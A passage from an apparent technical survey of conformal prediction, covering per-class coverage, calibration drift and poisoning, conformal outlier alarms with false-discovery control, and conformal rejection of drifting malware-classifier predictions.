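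This adjustment does not guarantee coverage for any single species. *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) reweights the calibration examples to guarantee coverage averaged over classes, so a rare species counts as much as a common one. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) estimates thresholds for classes that have no calibration examples. It predicts each threshold from the classifier's parameters, using classes that do have examples to learn how the two are related.

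Rare classes can also disable an alarm when the predictor is calibrated by class. A class with n_y calibration examples never has a p-value below 1/(n_y + 1), so a class with 18 or fewer has a p-value above 0.05 for every input. Because credibility is the largest p-value across classes, even one such class prevents an alarm set at 0.05 from ever going off. Calibrating by class at this threshold therefore requires at least 19 examples in every class, or pooling the rare ones.

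### Why no method can cover every input equally

A patient would like 90% coverage for people exactly like them, but a guarantee for each class does not provide that. Vovk proved that this stronger guarantee is impossible without assumptions about the distribution.

Suppose a method has this guarantee and receives a photograph of a cat. All photographs very close to this one could conceivably show dogs, while every other photograph shows what it appears to show. The calibration set would almost certainly contain no photographs from such a small region, so the data would look the same whether or not this is true. To keep its guarantee in both cases, the method has to include "dog" in its prediction set with probability at least 1 − α. The same argument applies to every other label, so with 1,000 classes and α = 0.1, the average set would contain at least 900 labels.

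The argument fails for inputs that recur exactly, such as answers to a short questionnaire, because the user can then collect many examples of the same input. It also fails if the user assumes that label probabilities change smoothly from one input to the next.

Relaxing the coverage requirement helps surprisingly little. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Foygel Barber and colleagues considered predictions of a number, such as a change in blood pressure, and required 95% coverage in every possible subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude solution is to require 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the errors fell in one such subgroup, they would affect at most 5% of it. This kind of solution gives very wide intervals, but they proved that no method can do essentially better. Weaker guarantees for classes and chosen groups are still available,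 and *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists them among the ways to partly avoid the impossibility.

### Calibration data that do not match later inputs

The simplest mistake is to calibrate on examples that the classifier was trained on. A network fits these better than new ones, so their scores are too low. For example, let the score be one minus the probability of the true label, and let the target coverage be 90%. If the network gives the true label a probability of at least 0.99 on 90% of its training pictures, the threshold is about 0.01. If it does so on only 60% of new pictures, coverage on them is 60%. Measuring coverage on fresh data reveals the problem, and calibrating on examples held out from training fixes it. Choosing a score or tuning its settings on the calibration set causes a weaker form of the same problem.

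A change in the source of inputs can lower coverage in the same way, as it did for the last 2,007 postal digits. Weighting the calibration examples can correct for covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between input and label does not. Each example's weight is how common such inputs are now divided by how common they were in the calibration data. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, a hospital calibrates on equal numbers of infant and adult brain scans, but 95% of its later patients are adults. An adult scan gets a weight of 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, and an infant scan gets 0.05/0.5 = 0.1. The threshold is the smallest score for which the calibration examples at or below it make up at least 1 − α of the total weight, which includes the new input's weight.

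Reweighting restores the guarantee if the weights are correct, but it reduces the effective size of the calibration set to (sum of weights)²/(sum of squared weights). For a thousand scans, half of each kind, that is about 550. Reweighting also cannot help with a kind of input that the calibration set lacks, because there are no examples to weight more heavily. If only the class frequencies change, class-conditional calibration needs no weights, since it calibrates each class only on its own examples.

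Dependence between examples is harder to notice. A thousand scans from 50 patients carry much less information than one scan from each of a thousand patients, so coverage varies more from one calibration set to another than the beta distribution predicts. If the same patients also appear in the test data, measured coverage can be close to the target and then drop for new patients. Splitting the data by patient and calibrating on one scan per patient avoids both problems, provided the patients are exchangeable.

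In data that arrive over time, dependence usually comes with drift, a gradual change in the distribution. A user can give recent examples more weight, for instance by keeping only the latest few hundred. Angelopoulos and Bates give a bound for weights that the user fixes in advance:

 coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 · (sum of wᵢdᵢ over the calibration examples)

Here wᵢ is example i's share of the total weight, and dᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how much its distribution differs from that of the new input. Nobody knows dᵢ in practice, so the bound justifies the approach but can't be computed. In their test on temperature forecasts, calibration on a moving window recovered quickly after an abrupt change and did better than calibration on all past data.

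Adaptive conformal inference, the subject of *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024), instead adjusts the significance level after every prediction:

 new level = old level + γ · (α − miss)

The miss is 1 if the set lacked the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises it by 0.001. The level cannot drift far below 0, where every set contains all labels and cannot miss, or far above 1, where every set is empty and always misses, so the long-run miss rate must approach α. If the level starts at 0.1, the miss rate over 10,000 inputs is within one percentage point of 10%, however the data change.

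This does not require exchangeable data, but it needs the true label soon after each prediction. It also controls only average coverage over the long run, so oversized prediction sets on one kind of input can offset a run of misses on another.

Wrong labels in the calibration set usually raise coverage of the true labels. A good classifier gives a randomly mislabelled example a high nonconformity score, which raises the threshold. Suppose the target coverage is 90%, 5% of the labels are wrong, and all the mislabelled examples score above the threshold. The 90% of scores at or below the threshold then all come from the 95% of examples with correct labels, so coverage of the true labels is 0.90/0.95, or about 95%. On a test set with the same labelling errors, measured coverage is still 90%, and the only sign of the extra coverage is larger prediction sets.

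Luo, Bao and colleagues (2024) report in *Game-Theoretic Defenses for Robust Conformal Prediction Against Adversarial Attacks in Medical Imaging* that Einbinder and co-authors found conformal prediction robust to random label noise, although some adversarial noise could defeat it. Systematic errors are more dangerous when the classifier has learned them too. If annotators regularly label one species as another, the wrong label gets a low score and the sets may omit the right one. Relabelling a random sample more carefully can reveal such errors. Penso and Goldberger's method estimates what the scores would have been without noise, so it depends on how well the user can model the noise.

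### Poisoned calibration data

An attacker who can alter the calibration set can move the threshold in either direction. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) studies an attacker who may change up to k calibration inputs, each by a limited amount, but leaves the labels unchanged. To reduce coverage, the attacker makes unusual calibration examples look typical, which makes the threshold too strict for ordinary inputs.

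An attacker who can set some of the calibration scores to any value can lower coverage by an amount that is easy to calculate. With n = 1,000 calibration examples and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 901st smallest score. If the attacker gives very low scores to 50 examples that were above the threshold, the new threshold is the score that used to rank 851st, and expected coverage drops from 90% to 85%. Checking the predictor on other poisoned data from the same source may not reveal the loss, so the user needs a clean test set.

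An attacker who wants to prevent an alarm would raise calibration scores instead. If 50 of the 1,000 calibration scores are higher than those of any later input, no p-value can fall below 51/1,001, and an alarm at 0.05 never goes off. With class-conditional calibration, the attacker needs fewer extreme scores. In a class with 100 calibration examples, five extreme scores keep that class's p-value at 6/101 or more for every input, and one such class is enough to keep credibility above 0.05. Prediction sets also grow, so an unexplained increase in their size is a warning sign.

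Robust calibration sets the threshold for the worst tampering an attacker could have done. Changing k examples can shift a score's rank by at most k places, so if up to 50 examples may have been altered, using the 951st smallest score instead of the 901st restores the coverage guarantee. If nobody has tampered with the data, coverage is then about 95% and the sets are larger than necessary. To allow for 100 or more altered examples, the required rank exceeds the number of scores, and the sets must include every label. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* uses optimisation to find a conservative threshold that also accounts for how far each input could have moved. Both methods need a correct limit on the number of altered examples. Raising the threshold protects coverage but does not restore warnings that the tampering has suppressed.

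*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) extends the threat model to attacks on the training data. It calls a prediction set "coverage reliable" if the attacker cannot remove a label from it and "size reliable" if the attacker cannot add one. According to Luo and colleagues, the defence trains several classifiers on different parts of the training data, calibrates them on separate subsets and combines their predictions. A few poisoned examples can then affect only a few parts, but the protection again depends on the attacker altering only a limited number of examples.

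### A checklist for a calibrated predictor

1. Measure coverage on fresh data. Compute all the scores once, split them at random into calibration and test parts at least 100 times, and check that average coverage is close to 1 − α. A single split varies more than the beta distribution implies because the test set is finite too, as *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) points out. With 1,000 examples in each part and α = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 1.3 points. Random splitting makes old and new examples exchangeable and so hides drift. Test separately on the most recent data, or on data from a new site.

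2. Measure coverage for each class and each important group. With 100 test examples in a class, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 3 points, and with fewer than ten the result means little. In Pl@ntNet-300K, 69% of the species have fewer than ten test examples, so users of such data have to combine species or collect more photographs.

3. Plot the distribution of set sizes, including empty sets. If nearly all sets have the same size, the predictor may not be separating easy inputs from hard ones. Measure coverage separately for sets with one label, two labels and more, because large sets can make up for small ones that are often wrong. Set sizes need no true labels, so they can be monitored after deployment, and a sudden change is a reason to label some recent inputs.

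4. Plot the p-values of the true labels. On exchangeable data they should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many near 0 suggest reused training data or harder inputs, while too many near 1 suggest easier inputs or mislabelled calibration examples. Look closely at the lowest values, where alarms operate. In Vovk's spam experiment, the p-values for each class looked roughly right overall, and the differences between classes became clear only at the low end. Be careful with standard tests of uniformity, because p-values that share a calibration set are not independent. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, showed that Fisher's method, a common way of combining p-values, can wrongly report a problem 20.5% of the time instead of 5% when the test set is three times as large as the calibration set.

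## Setting an alarm for inputs unlike the training data

A user with a calibrated predictor can turn it into an alarm by adding one rule: flag every input whose credibility is at most α. Since credibility is never lower than the p-value of the true label, an ordinary input satisfies

 P(credibility ≤ α) ≤ P(p-value of the true label ≤ α) ≤ α

The alarm goes off exactly when the prediction set at level α is empty. Because of the coverage guarantee, it flags at most a fraction α of ordinary inputs on average.

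The actual false alarm rate can be well below α, because a wrong label may fit an odd input better than the true one. In the earlier example of two plant species with leaf lengths centred on 5 cm and 8 cm, the density score with α = 0.05 accepts any leaf within 1.96 cm of either centre. The alarm flags only leaves shorter than 3.04 cm or longer than 9.96 cm. An unusually long leaf of species A is accepted as species B, so about 2.5% of ordinary leaves set off the alarm, half the 5% bound.

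### Scoring the input alone

An alarm doesn't need labels at all. The user can choose a score s(x) that measures how strange the input is as a whole, and compare it with the scores of n held-out ordinary inputs:

 p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x)) / (n + 1)

The alarm flags x when p(x) is at most α. Laxhammar and Falkman introduced this method, conformal anomaly detection, in 2011. Their 2015 version fits the scoring model once, on separate training data, as split conformal prediction does. The same ranking argument as before gives the false alarm rate. If there are no ties, an ordinary input is equally likely to hold any rank, so the rate is ⌊α(n + 1)⌋/(n + 1).

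This rate is almost exactly α, whereas the credibility alarm flags ordinary inputs at a rate below α. Suppose the botanist scores each leaf by its distance from the nearer of the two centres. About 95% of ordinary leaves lie within 1.64 cm of a centre, so the label-free alarm flags leaves shorter than 3.36 cm or longer than 9.64 cm. A 9.8 cm leaf sets off this alarm but not the credibility alarm, because its credibility of 0.07 is too high.

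The label-free alarm also pools calibration examples from all the classes, so a rare class with few examples can't stop it from going off. But pooling can concentrate false alarms in one class. If one species varied much more than the other, most of the ordinary leaves flagged would be from that species. A credibility alarm calibrated separately for each class keeps the false alarm rate at or below α for each species.

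### No guarantee of detection

Both bounds apply only to ordinary inputs. The detection rate depends on how the score ranks bad inputs against ordinary ones, which the theorem does not constrain. If the score is random noise, the alarm flags bad inputs at rate α, the same as ordinary ones. If bad inputs tend to get lower scores than ordinary ones, the alarm flags them less often than it would by chance. The false alarm bound holds in both cases.

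A more powerful model doesn't remove this risk. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) compares several scores for conformal outlier detection. A score from a deep neural network did well on images, but the network can overfit if its training goes badly, and outlier detection then fails completely.

A user who has a sample of the inputs the alarm should catch can limit the rate of missed detections. For example, *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) controls the miss rate of a camera-based fire alarm. A developer can set such an alarm's threshold from the scores of held-out fire images, so that it misses only a chosen share of fires. This relies on future fires resembling the collected ones. Nobody has a representative sample of everything that is unlike the training data, and an attacker can produce inputs unlike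 any in the sample.

### iDECODe

In *iDECODe*, Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2022) built a label-free alarm by training a network to compare an image with a transformed copy and identify the transformation. The transformations rescaled the image by a factor of 0.8 to 1.2, rotated it by a multiple of 90 degrees and shifted its corners. The network learned this task on ordinary images, so its errors should be larger on images of another kind.

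The score is the squared difference between the true and the predicted parameters of the transformation, added up over several random copies:

 s(x) = (sum of ‖M(gᵢ(x)) − gᵢ‖² over random transformations g₁ to gₖ)

Here M(gᵢ(x)) is the network's prediction for the copy gᵢ(x). An unfamiliar image may behave like an ordinary one under a single transformation, but is less likely to under many. Each calibration image gets its own random transformations, drawn the same way as those for a new image, so the scores stay exchangeable and the false alarm bound applies.

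Kaur and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and images from five other collections as the unfamiliar data. With calibration sets of 1,000 images, the average false alarm rate stayed below every chosen limit from 5% to 50%. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images detected at a false alarm rate of 10%. In the softmax column, the score is an ordinary classifier's largest softmax probability.

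| Unfamiliar images | Softmax | iDECODe, 1 copy | iDECODe, 5 copies | iDECODe, 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 55.7 | 84.1 | 93.8 | 97.1 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 66.1 | 55.7 | 64.2 | 67.5 |
| ImageNet | 59.1 | 60.7 | 70.3 | 73.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.5 | 43.8 | 48.7 | 51.2 |
| Places365 (places) | 52.8 | 88.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

With 20 copies, the alarm detected nearly all the house numbers but only about half of the CIFAR-100 images, which show objects and animals much like those in CIFAR-10. It was hardly better than softmax on CIFAR-100. Using the raw score without p-values gave almost the same detection rates as one copy with p-values, so the conformal step added the bound on false alarms but did not improve detection.

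The method did worse on sound. Kaur and colleagues compared a classifier's outputs for recordings before and after masking some times and frequencies. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random ordinary one, where chance is 50%. With 20 copies, the average AUROC was 60%, compared with 55% for softmax.

The image detector iDECODe was also tested on CIFAR-10 images altered by four standard adversarial attacks (FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and CW) to fool two classifiers. Its AUROC was between 95.0% and 96.6% for all eight combinations of attack and classifier. An earlier detector, trained on FGSM examples, reached 99.9% on FGSM but only 78% and 83% on DeepFool. iDECODe's performance varied less across attacks, and it needed no attack examples for training. However, an AUROC of 96% doesn't determine the detection rate at a low false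 alarm rate such as 1%. The attacks also targeted only the classifiers, so the results don't cover an attacker who knows about the detector.

### Two recent detectors

A detector can also combine different scores. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) used networks trained to give similar features to altered copies of the same image and different features to different images. Its largest detector computes six kinds of score, such as similarity to the nearest training image, for each of four rotations of the input.

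The method converts each of these 24 scores to a z-value, which follows a standard bell curve for ordinary inputs, so that the scores are comparable. If higher z-values mean stranger inputs, a z-value above 0.25 adds z²/2 to the total, and a lower one adds about z/4. A z-value of 3 therefore adds 4.5, while a z-value of −1 subtracts only about 0.3, so several normal scores can't cancel a very strange one. The formula wrongly treats the z-values as independent, but this doesn't affect the false alarm bound, because the conformal p-value compares the total with the totals of held-out ordinary images.

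With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data and a false alarm rate of 5%, this detector caught 99.3% of house numbers, 95.7% of ImageNet images and 54.3% of CIFAR-100 images. An older score, based on the distance between an image's features and the class averages, caught 11.7%, 4.3% and 21.2%. Its result on ImageNet was worse than the 5% expected from flagging images at random. Reehorst and Schniter set these thresholds on the test images, so the figures can be used to compare the scores but not to test the bound.

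A harder test treated nine CIFAR-10 classes as ordinary and the tenth as unfamiliar. At a false alarm rate of 25%, the 24-score detector flagged 99% of frogs but only 36% of cars. Cars may have been harder to detect because trucks, which look similar, were among the ordinary classes. Using only the four scores from a classifier of image classes and rotations raised the average detection rate from 75% to 80%, so adding scores can make detection worse.

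Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, train the classifier itself to separate ordinary inputs from artificial outliers. They create each outlier by moving away from a class average in directions where real examples vary little, until its nonconformity score lies between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the calibration scores. This range keeps the outliers from being either trivial or indistinguishable from real data. In an exploratory experiment, they calibrated each class separately on fresh data and used credibility as the alarm.

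With a distance score, AUROC was 98.9% for handwritten digits in the wrong colours, 63.7% for defective industrial objects, 50.0% for unfamiliar dog breeds and 37.6% for eye diseases absent from training. Karzanov and Detyniecki suggest that the dog and industrial datasets had too few calibration examples per class, which makes the p-values coarse. The coloured digits had about 600 per class.

With another score, which doesn't depend on the label, AUROC for the dogs was 2.4%. Ties between coarse p-values could explain an AUROC of 50%, but not one this far below it, because converting a score to a p-value never reverses the order of two inputs. The score itself must have ranked nearly all the unfamiliar dogs as more typical than the familiar ones, so collecting more calibration examples would not fix the problem.

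### When most alarms are false

Even a good detector can be wrong nearly every time it goes off if bad inputs are rare. Suppose a service receives a million inputs, of which 100 are bad, and its detector has a false alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 80%. The detector catches 80 of the bad inputs. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 ordinary ones, which is 9,999. Of the 10,079 flagged inputs, fewer than 1 in 100 are bad.

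Most of the same alarm's flags are correct where bad inputs are common. If a hospital receives 1,000 scans and 50 come from an unfamiliar scanner, the alarm catches 40 of those 50 and flags about 10 ordinary scans, so four flags in five are correct. The significance level limits the share of ordinary inputs that the alarm flags, but the share of flags that are wrong also depends on the detection rate and on how common bad inputs are.

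### Controlling the share of false discoveries

If inputs arrive in batches, the user can control the share of wrong flags more directly. The false discovery rate is the expected share of ordinary inputs among the flagged ones, counted as zero if the alarm flags nothing. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps it below a target t for a batch of m inputs:

1. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
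2. Find the largest r for which the r-th lowest p-value is at most r · t/m.
3. Flag the r inputs with the lowest p-values. If no such r exists, flag nothing.

For 1,000 inputs and a target of 10%, an input needs a p-value of at most 0.0001 if it is the only one flagged, but at most 0.005 if the procedure flags 50. The threshold is more lenient when many inputs look strange because a few false alarms then make up a small share of the flags.

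The original proof assumed independent p-values, but conformal p-values from one calibration set are not independent. If the calibration set contains few strange examples, every new input gets a lower p-value. Bates and colleagues showed that the p-values of two ordinary inputs have a correlation of 1/(n + 2), where n is the size of the calibration set. This is about 0.001 for n = 1,000, but the effect accumulates over many pairs. Fisher's method combines the p-values of all m test inputs into one sum, and the correlation multiplies the variance of that sum by about 1 + m/n. That is why Fisher's method raised false warnings in the calibration check described earlier. As the test set becomes much larger than the calibration set, the method's false alarm rate approaches 50%.

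Bates and colleagues proved that conformal p-values have a strong form of positive dependence, under which the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is known to work. The false discovery rate is then at most the target multiplied by the share of ordinary inputs in the batch. The proof requires the ordinary inputs to be independent of one another and of the calibration data, but the outliers may depend on one another. Storey's correction, which estimates the share of ordinary inputs in order to flag more inputs, also keeps the rate below the target, even though it can fail with other positively dependent p-values.

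The procedure needs the whole batch before it flags anything, so it doesn't suit a service that must answer each input immediately. Alarms that accumulate evidence over a sequence of inputs use different methods.

### How many calibration examples a rare outlier needs

A conformal p-value is never below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration examples, so a single outlier in a large batch is hard to flag. As calculated above, flagging one outlier among 1,000 inputs at a 10% false discovery rate requires a p-value of at most 0.0001. The user therefore needs at least 9,999 calibration examples, and the outlier must score higher than all of them.

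With only 999 calibration examples, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001, so the procedure flags either no inputs or at least ten. It can never flag just one outlier, however unusual. For the service with a million inputs, flagging 100 of them at the same target requires p-values of 0.00001, which takes at least 99,999 calibration examples.

This drawback comes from making no assumptions about the distribution of the scores. If the user knew that ordinary scores followed a bell curve, a score ten standard deviations above the mean would have a p-value far below 0.0001, even with only a few hundred examples. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that methods with an accurate model of the data may be more powerful than conformal ones when outliers are extreme but rare.

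### Alarms for one fixed calibration set

With one fixed calibration set, the false alarm rate and the false discovery rate can exceed their limits, just as coverage can fall below 1 − α. The false alarm rate varies more relative to its limit when α is small, because fewer calibration scores lie above the threshold. With 1,600 calibration examples and α = 0.01, the actual rate has about a 3% chance of exceeding 0.015. At α = 0.1, it almost never exceeds 0.15.

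Reehorst and Schniter correct for this with a stricter threshold, the highest one that keeps the rate below α for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets. For α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the alarm should flag p-values up to about 0.020 with 100 calibration examples, 0.041 with 1,000 and 0.047 with 10,000.

This correction covers one threshold chosen in advance, but the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold depends on the batch. Bates and colleagues therefore adjust the p-values so that, for at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets, they are valid at every threshold at once. For a fixed calibration set, the adjusted p-values of different inputs are independent, so the user can combine them with any standard method. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, one version of the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the lowest possible value from 0.001 to 0.0046. Under this version, the user would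 need about 46,000 calibration examples instead of 9,999 to flag the single outlier among 1,000 inputs.

Bates and colleagues measured the tradeoff on seven datasets in which 10% of the test inputs were outliers. They scored inputs with an isolation forest, a set of random decision trees that separates unusual examples from the rest in few steps. They then applied Benjamini–Hochberg with Storey's correction and a target false discovery rate of 20%. The last two columns give the false discovery rate that only one in ten calibration sets exceeded.

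| Data | Outliers found, standard p-values | Outliers found, adjusted p-values | High-end false discovery rate, standard | High-end false discovery rate, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 98.1% | 98.0% | 22.8% | 19.8% |
| KDDCup99 (network intrusions) | 75.4% | 68.4% | 23.0% | 16.8% |
| Credit card fraud | 67.9% | 61.1% | 22.8% | 20.2% |
| Digits | 41.7% | 9.6% | 26.6% | 17.3% |
| Mammography | 17.6% | 5.9% | 28.6% | 17.0% |
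| Cover | 1.2% | 0.6% | 29.7% | 14.8% |
| ALOI | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.8% | 0.0% |

The adjustment slightly reduced the share of outliers found where the score separated them well, and greatly reduced it on the digits and mammograms. The same guarantee applied to all seven datasets, but the share of outliers found ranged from 0% to 98%.

Groups of inputs are easier to judge than single ones. Bates and colleagues put the digits into groups of ten and tested only whether each group contained any outliers. Standard p-values identified 97% of the groups that did, at a stricter target of 10%. Half of the inputs in each of those groups were outliers, so this approach would help most when outliers arrive together from one source.

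The false discovery rate is an average over batches, so the share of wrong flags in one batch may be higher. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) gives upper bounds on this share that hold for all thresholds at once, so a user can see the results before deciding how many inputs to flag.

### Choosing α and reviewing the flags

The right α depends on what happens to a flagged input. If the system only asks the user for another photograph, a false alarm rate of 1% may be acceptable. If a person spends two minutes checking each flag, the service with a million inputs needs 336 hours of checking to find its 80 bad inputs, or about four hours for each one. According to *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), many false positives also cause alert fatigue, in which people stop trusting the alarm.

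The user can get a starting value for α by dividing the number of flags that reviewers can handle by the expected number of inputs. A team that can examine 500 flags per million inputs needs an α of about 0.0005, which takes at least 1,999 calibration examples. With a detection rate of 80%, α would have to be about 0.00008 for half of the flags to be correct, which would take about 12,500 calibration examples. The detection rate usually falls as α does, so the user should measure it again at the new threshold.

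A second check on the flagged inputs can reduce the work. If the second check also has a 1% false alarm rate and an 80% detection rate, and its errors are independent of the first alarm's, about 100 false flags and 64 correct ones remain. But scores from similar networks often fail on the same inputs, so the second check should use different information, such as the sender's history or a second sensor.

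Requiring two detectors to agree before flagging an input lowers the false alarm rate, but flagging it when either one goes off raises the rate. *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (2026) notes that conformal calibration controls false alarms for each detector separately, not for several detectors jointly. A user who flags an input when any of five detectors goes off can keep the total false alarm rate to at most 1% by setting each detector at 0.2%.

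Reviewers should know how many false flags to expect, so that they don't treat each flag as proof of an attack. They also shouldn't update the calibration set only with flagged inputs that turn out to be ordinary. These inputs have high scores, so adding them raises the p-values of later inputs with somewhat lower scores, which makes the alarm less likely to flag those later inputs. Adding a random sample of recent inputs, checked by a person, avoids this bias.

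Reviewing flagged inputs doesn't reveal how many bad inputs the alarm missed. In the example, 20 bad inputs remain among 989,921 unflagged ones, so a reviewer who checked 1,000 of them at random would have about a 2% chance of finding one. A more practical test is to insert known bad inputs and count how many the alarm catches, although this measures detection only for the kinds of input the tester thought to include.

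## Rejecting malware predictions as malware changes

Malware authors rewrite their programs to avoid detection, and ordinary software changes as developers add features. A classifier trained on last year's apps therefore makes more mistakes over time, a problem security researchers call concept drift. One response is to reject the predictions that the training data no longer support and send those apps to an analyst. In *Transcend*, Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017) used conformal p-values to choose which predictions to reject. They wanted to detect that a classifier was becoming outdated before its performance dropped.

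### The p-value of the predicted class

Conformal evaluation leaves the prediction to an existing classifier, then compares the new app with calibration apps of the predicted class. The resulting p-value is called the prediction's credibility, although credibility usually means the largest p-value over all labels, which may belong to a class other than the predicted one.

Suppose an app has a p-value of 0.32 for "benign" and 0.08 for "malicious". A conformal predictor would answer "benign", with credibility 0.32 and confidence 1 − 0.08 = 0.92. If the existing classifier answers "malicious", conformal evaluation gives that answer credibility 0.08 and confidence 1 − 0.32 = 0.68. *Transcending TRANSCEND* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) considers the two definitions equivalent in practice if the nonconformity score is reasonable.

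The new definition weakens the bound on false alarms, because a wrongly predicted class can have a lower p-value than the true label. On exchangeable data, a fixed threshold of 0.05 therefore rejects correct predictions for at most about 5% of the examples in each class, but doesn't limit how many wrong predictions are rejected. This is a small loss, since the user wants to reject wrong predictions.

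Most of the experiments use Drebin, an Android malware detector. It records which features an app has, such as permissions and web addresses, and gives each feature a weight. The sum of these weights determines whether the app falls on the benign or malicious side of a boundary. A natural nonconformity score is the negative of the app's distance from this boundary, so apps close to it count as strange.

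### A rejection threshold for each class

The user chooses one threshold for benign predictions and another for malicious ones:

1. Predict the class of each calibration app and compute the p-value of that class.
2. Use the true labels to mark each prediction as right or wrong.
3. Try many pairs of thresholds, and keep the pair that gives the best results on accepted predictions without rejecting more than a set share.
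4. Reject any later prediction whose p-value is below the threshold for its class.

Barbero and colleagues maximised the F1 score of the accepted predictions while rejecting less than 15% of the calibration apps. F1 combines the share of malware that the classifier catches with the share of its malware verdicts that are correct:

 F1 = 2 · caught malware / (2 · caught malware + missed malware + false alarms)

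Without a limit on rejections, the search could reach a high F1 by accepting only a few very safe predictions. The original method tried every pair of thresholds on a grid. In one test, Barbero and colleagues reached an F1 of 0.99 both with a grid of 1,317,520 pairs and with a random search of at most 10,000, but the random search left more false alarms (3,259 compared with 2,187).

### Avoiding one retraining per example

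The original evaluator is transductive. It removes each training app in turn, retrains the classifier on the rest and computes a p-value for the removed app. Barbero and colleagues estimated that this would take 1.9 years of processor time on their data if the classifier took ten minutes to train. They proposed three versions that need less computation. Those that use folds divide the training data into ten equal parts.

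| Evaluator | Calibration | Processor time |
|---|---|---|
| Transductive | Removes one app at a time | 1.9 years (estimate) |
| Approximate transductive | Removes one fold at a time and pools the p-values | 46.1 hours |
| Inductive | Holds out one calibration set, as in split conformal prediction | 11.5 hours |
| Cross-conformal | Holds out each fold in turn and keeps all ten classifiers | about 36 hours |

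The approximate version assumes that removing a whole fold moves the boundary about as little as removing one app. The inductive version avoids this assumption, but its results depend on which apps end up in the calibration set. In the cross-conformal version, each of the ten classifiers accepts or rejects the new app using its own calibration fold, and the majority vote is final. The ten classifiers can run in parallel, so this version doesn't have to take longer than the inductive one.

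On a sample of Windows programs small enough for the transductive evaluator, the F1 of accepted predictions was 0.97 for the transductive and approximate versions, 0.94 for the inductive version and 1.00 for the cross-conformal version. The versions that need less computation therefore seem to lose little in F1.

### From Drebin to Marvin

*Machine Learning Techniques for Evolving Threats* (Jordaney, 2019) describes a test in which Drebin was trained on about 129,000 apps from 2010–2012, then tested on 4,500 benign and 4,500 malicious apps from Marvin, a collection that runs to 2014. Drebin detected only 1,610 of the malicious apps, or 36%.

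Conformal evaluation rejected 2,627 predictions. Of these, 2,386 were for malicious apps that Drebin had called benign, and 241 were for benign apps that it had classified correctly. Recall, the share of malware caught, rose to 76% among the accepted apps, but the number caught stayed at 1,610. Another 504 malicious apps were still accepted as benign.

Half of the test apps were malicious, which makes the rejections look more accurate than they would be in an app store. About 91% of the rejected predictions were wrong. If only 10% of the apps were malicious and the rejection rates within each class stayed the same, about 52% of the rejected predictions would be wrong.

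The rejected apps were also useful for retraining. After Jordaney added them to the training data with their correct labels, Drebin caught 94% of the malware in a new batch of Marvin apps.

### Four years of Android apps

Barbero and colleagues argue that combining two collections made the drift in that test unnaturally easy to detect. They instead took 232,848 benign and 26,387 malicious apps from a single collection, AndroZoo. They trained and calibrated on apps from 2014 and tested on each month from 2015 to 2018. The feature distributions of training and test malware differed much less than in the earlier test. Their average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions, was 190 instead of 697.

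This kind of test needs to split the data by time. Malware comes in families of similar programs, so a random split puts later variants of a family in the training data and makes the classifier look better at recognising new malware than it is. The share of malware in the test data should also be realistic, and here it was about 10%.

The table gives the area under the monthly F1 curve for the 48 test months. Barbero and colleagues also set thresholds on the classifier's own probabilities, using the same data splits.

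| Evaluator | No rejection | Accepted, by p-value | Rejected, by p-value | Accepted, by probability | Rejected, by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate transductive | 0.480 | 0.829 | 0.000 | 0.531 | 0.410 |
| Inductive | 0.440 | 0.762 | 0.000 | 0.388 | 0.426 |
| Cross-conformal | 0.483 | 0.950 | 0.064 | 0.532 | 0.410 |

Without rejection, the classifier deteriorated badly within a year. With p-value thresholds, the approximate and inductive versions kept F1 above 0.8 on accepted apps for two years. Adding thresholds on confidence raised the inductive version from 0.762 to 0.887 but barely changed the other two. With probability thresholds, the inductive version's accepted predictions had a lower F1 than its rejected ones.

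F1 ignores benign apps that the classifier gets right, so an F1 of zero among rejected predictions shows only that the classifier correctly identified no malware among them. Barbero and colleagues, however, interpret it as proof that all of the rejected predictions were wrong. The rejected predictions in the Marvin test would also have an F1 of zero, although 241 of them were correct.

The method also worked on other files. On Windows programs from 2017, it rejected more predictions during a sudden rise in unfamiliar malware and made no additional errors. On PDF files collected over five weeks, when little changed, it raised the F1 of accepted predictions to 1.0. It rejected some correctly detected malware in two of the test periods.

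### Why p-values did better than probabilities

For a single Drebin classifier, p-values add no information to the probabilities. An app's p-value and its probability of belonging to its predicted class both rise with its distance from the decision boundary. Both therefore rank the apps within each predicted class in the same order, so for any pair of p-value thresholds, some pair of probability thresholds could reject the same apps.

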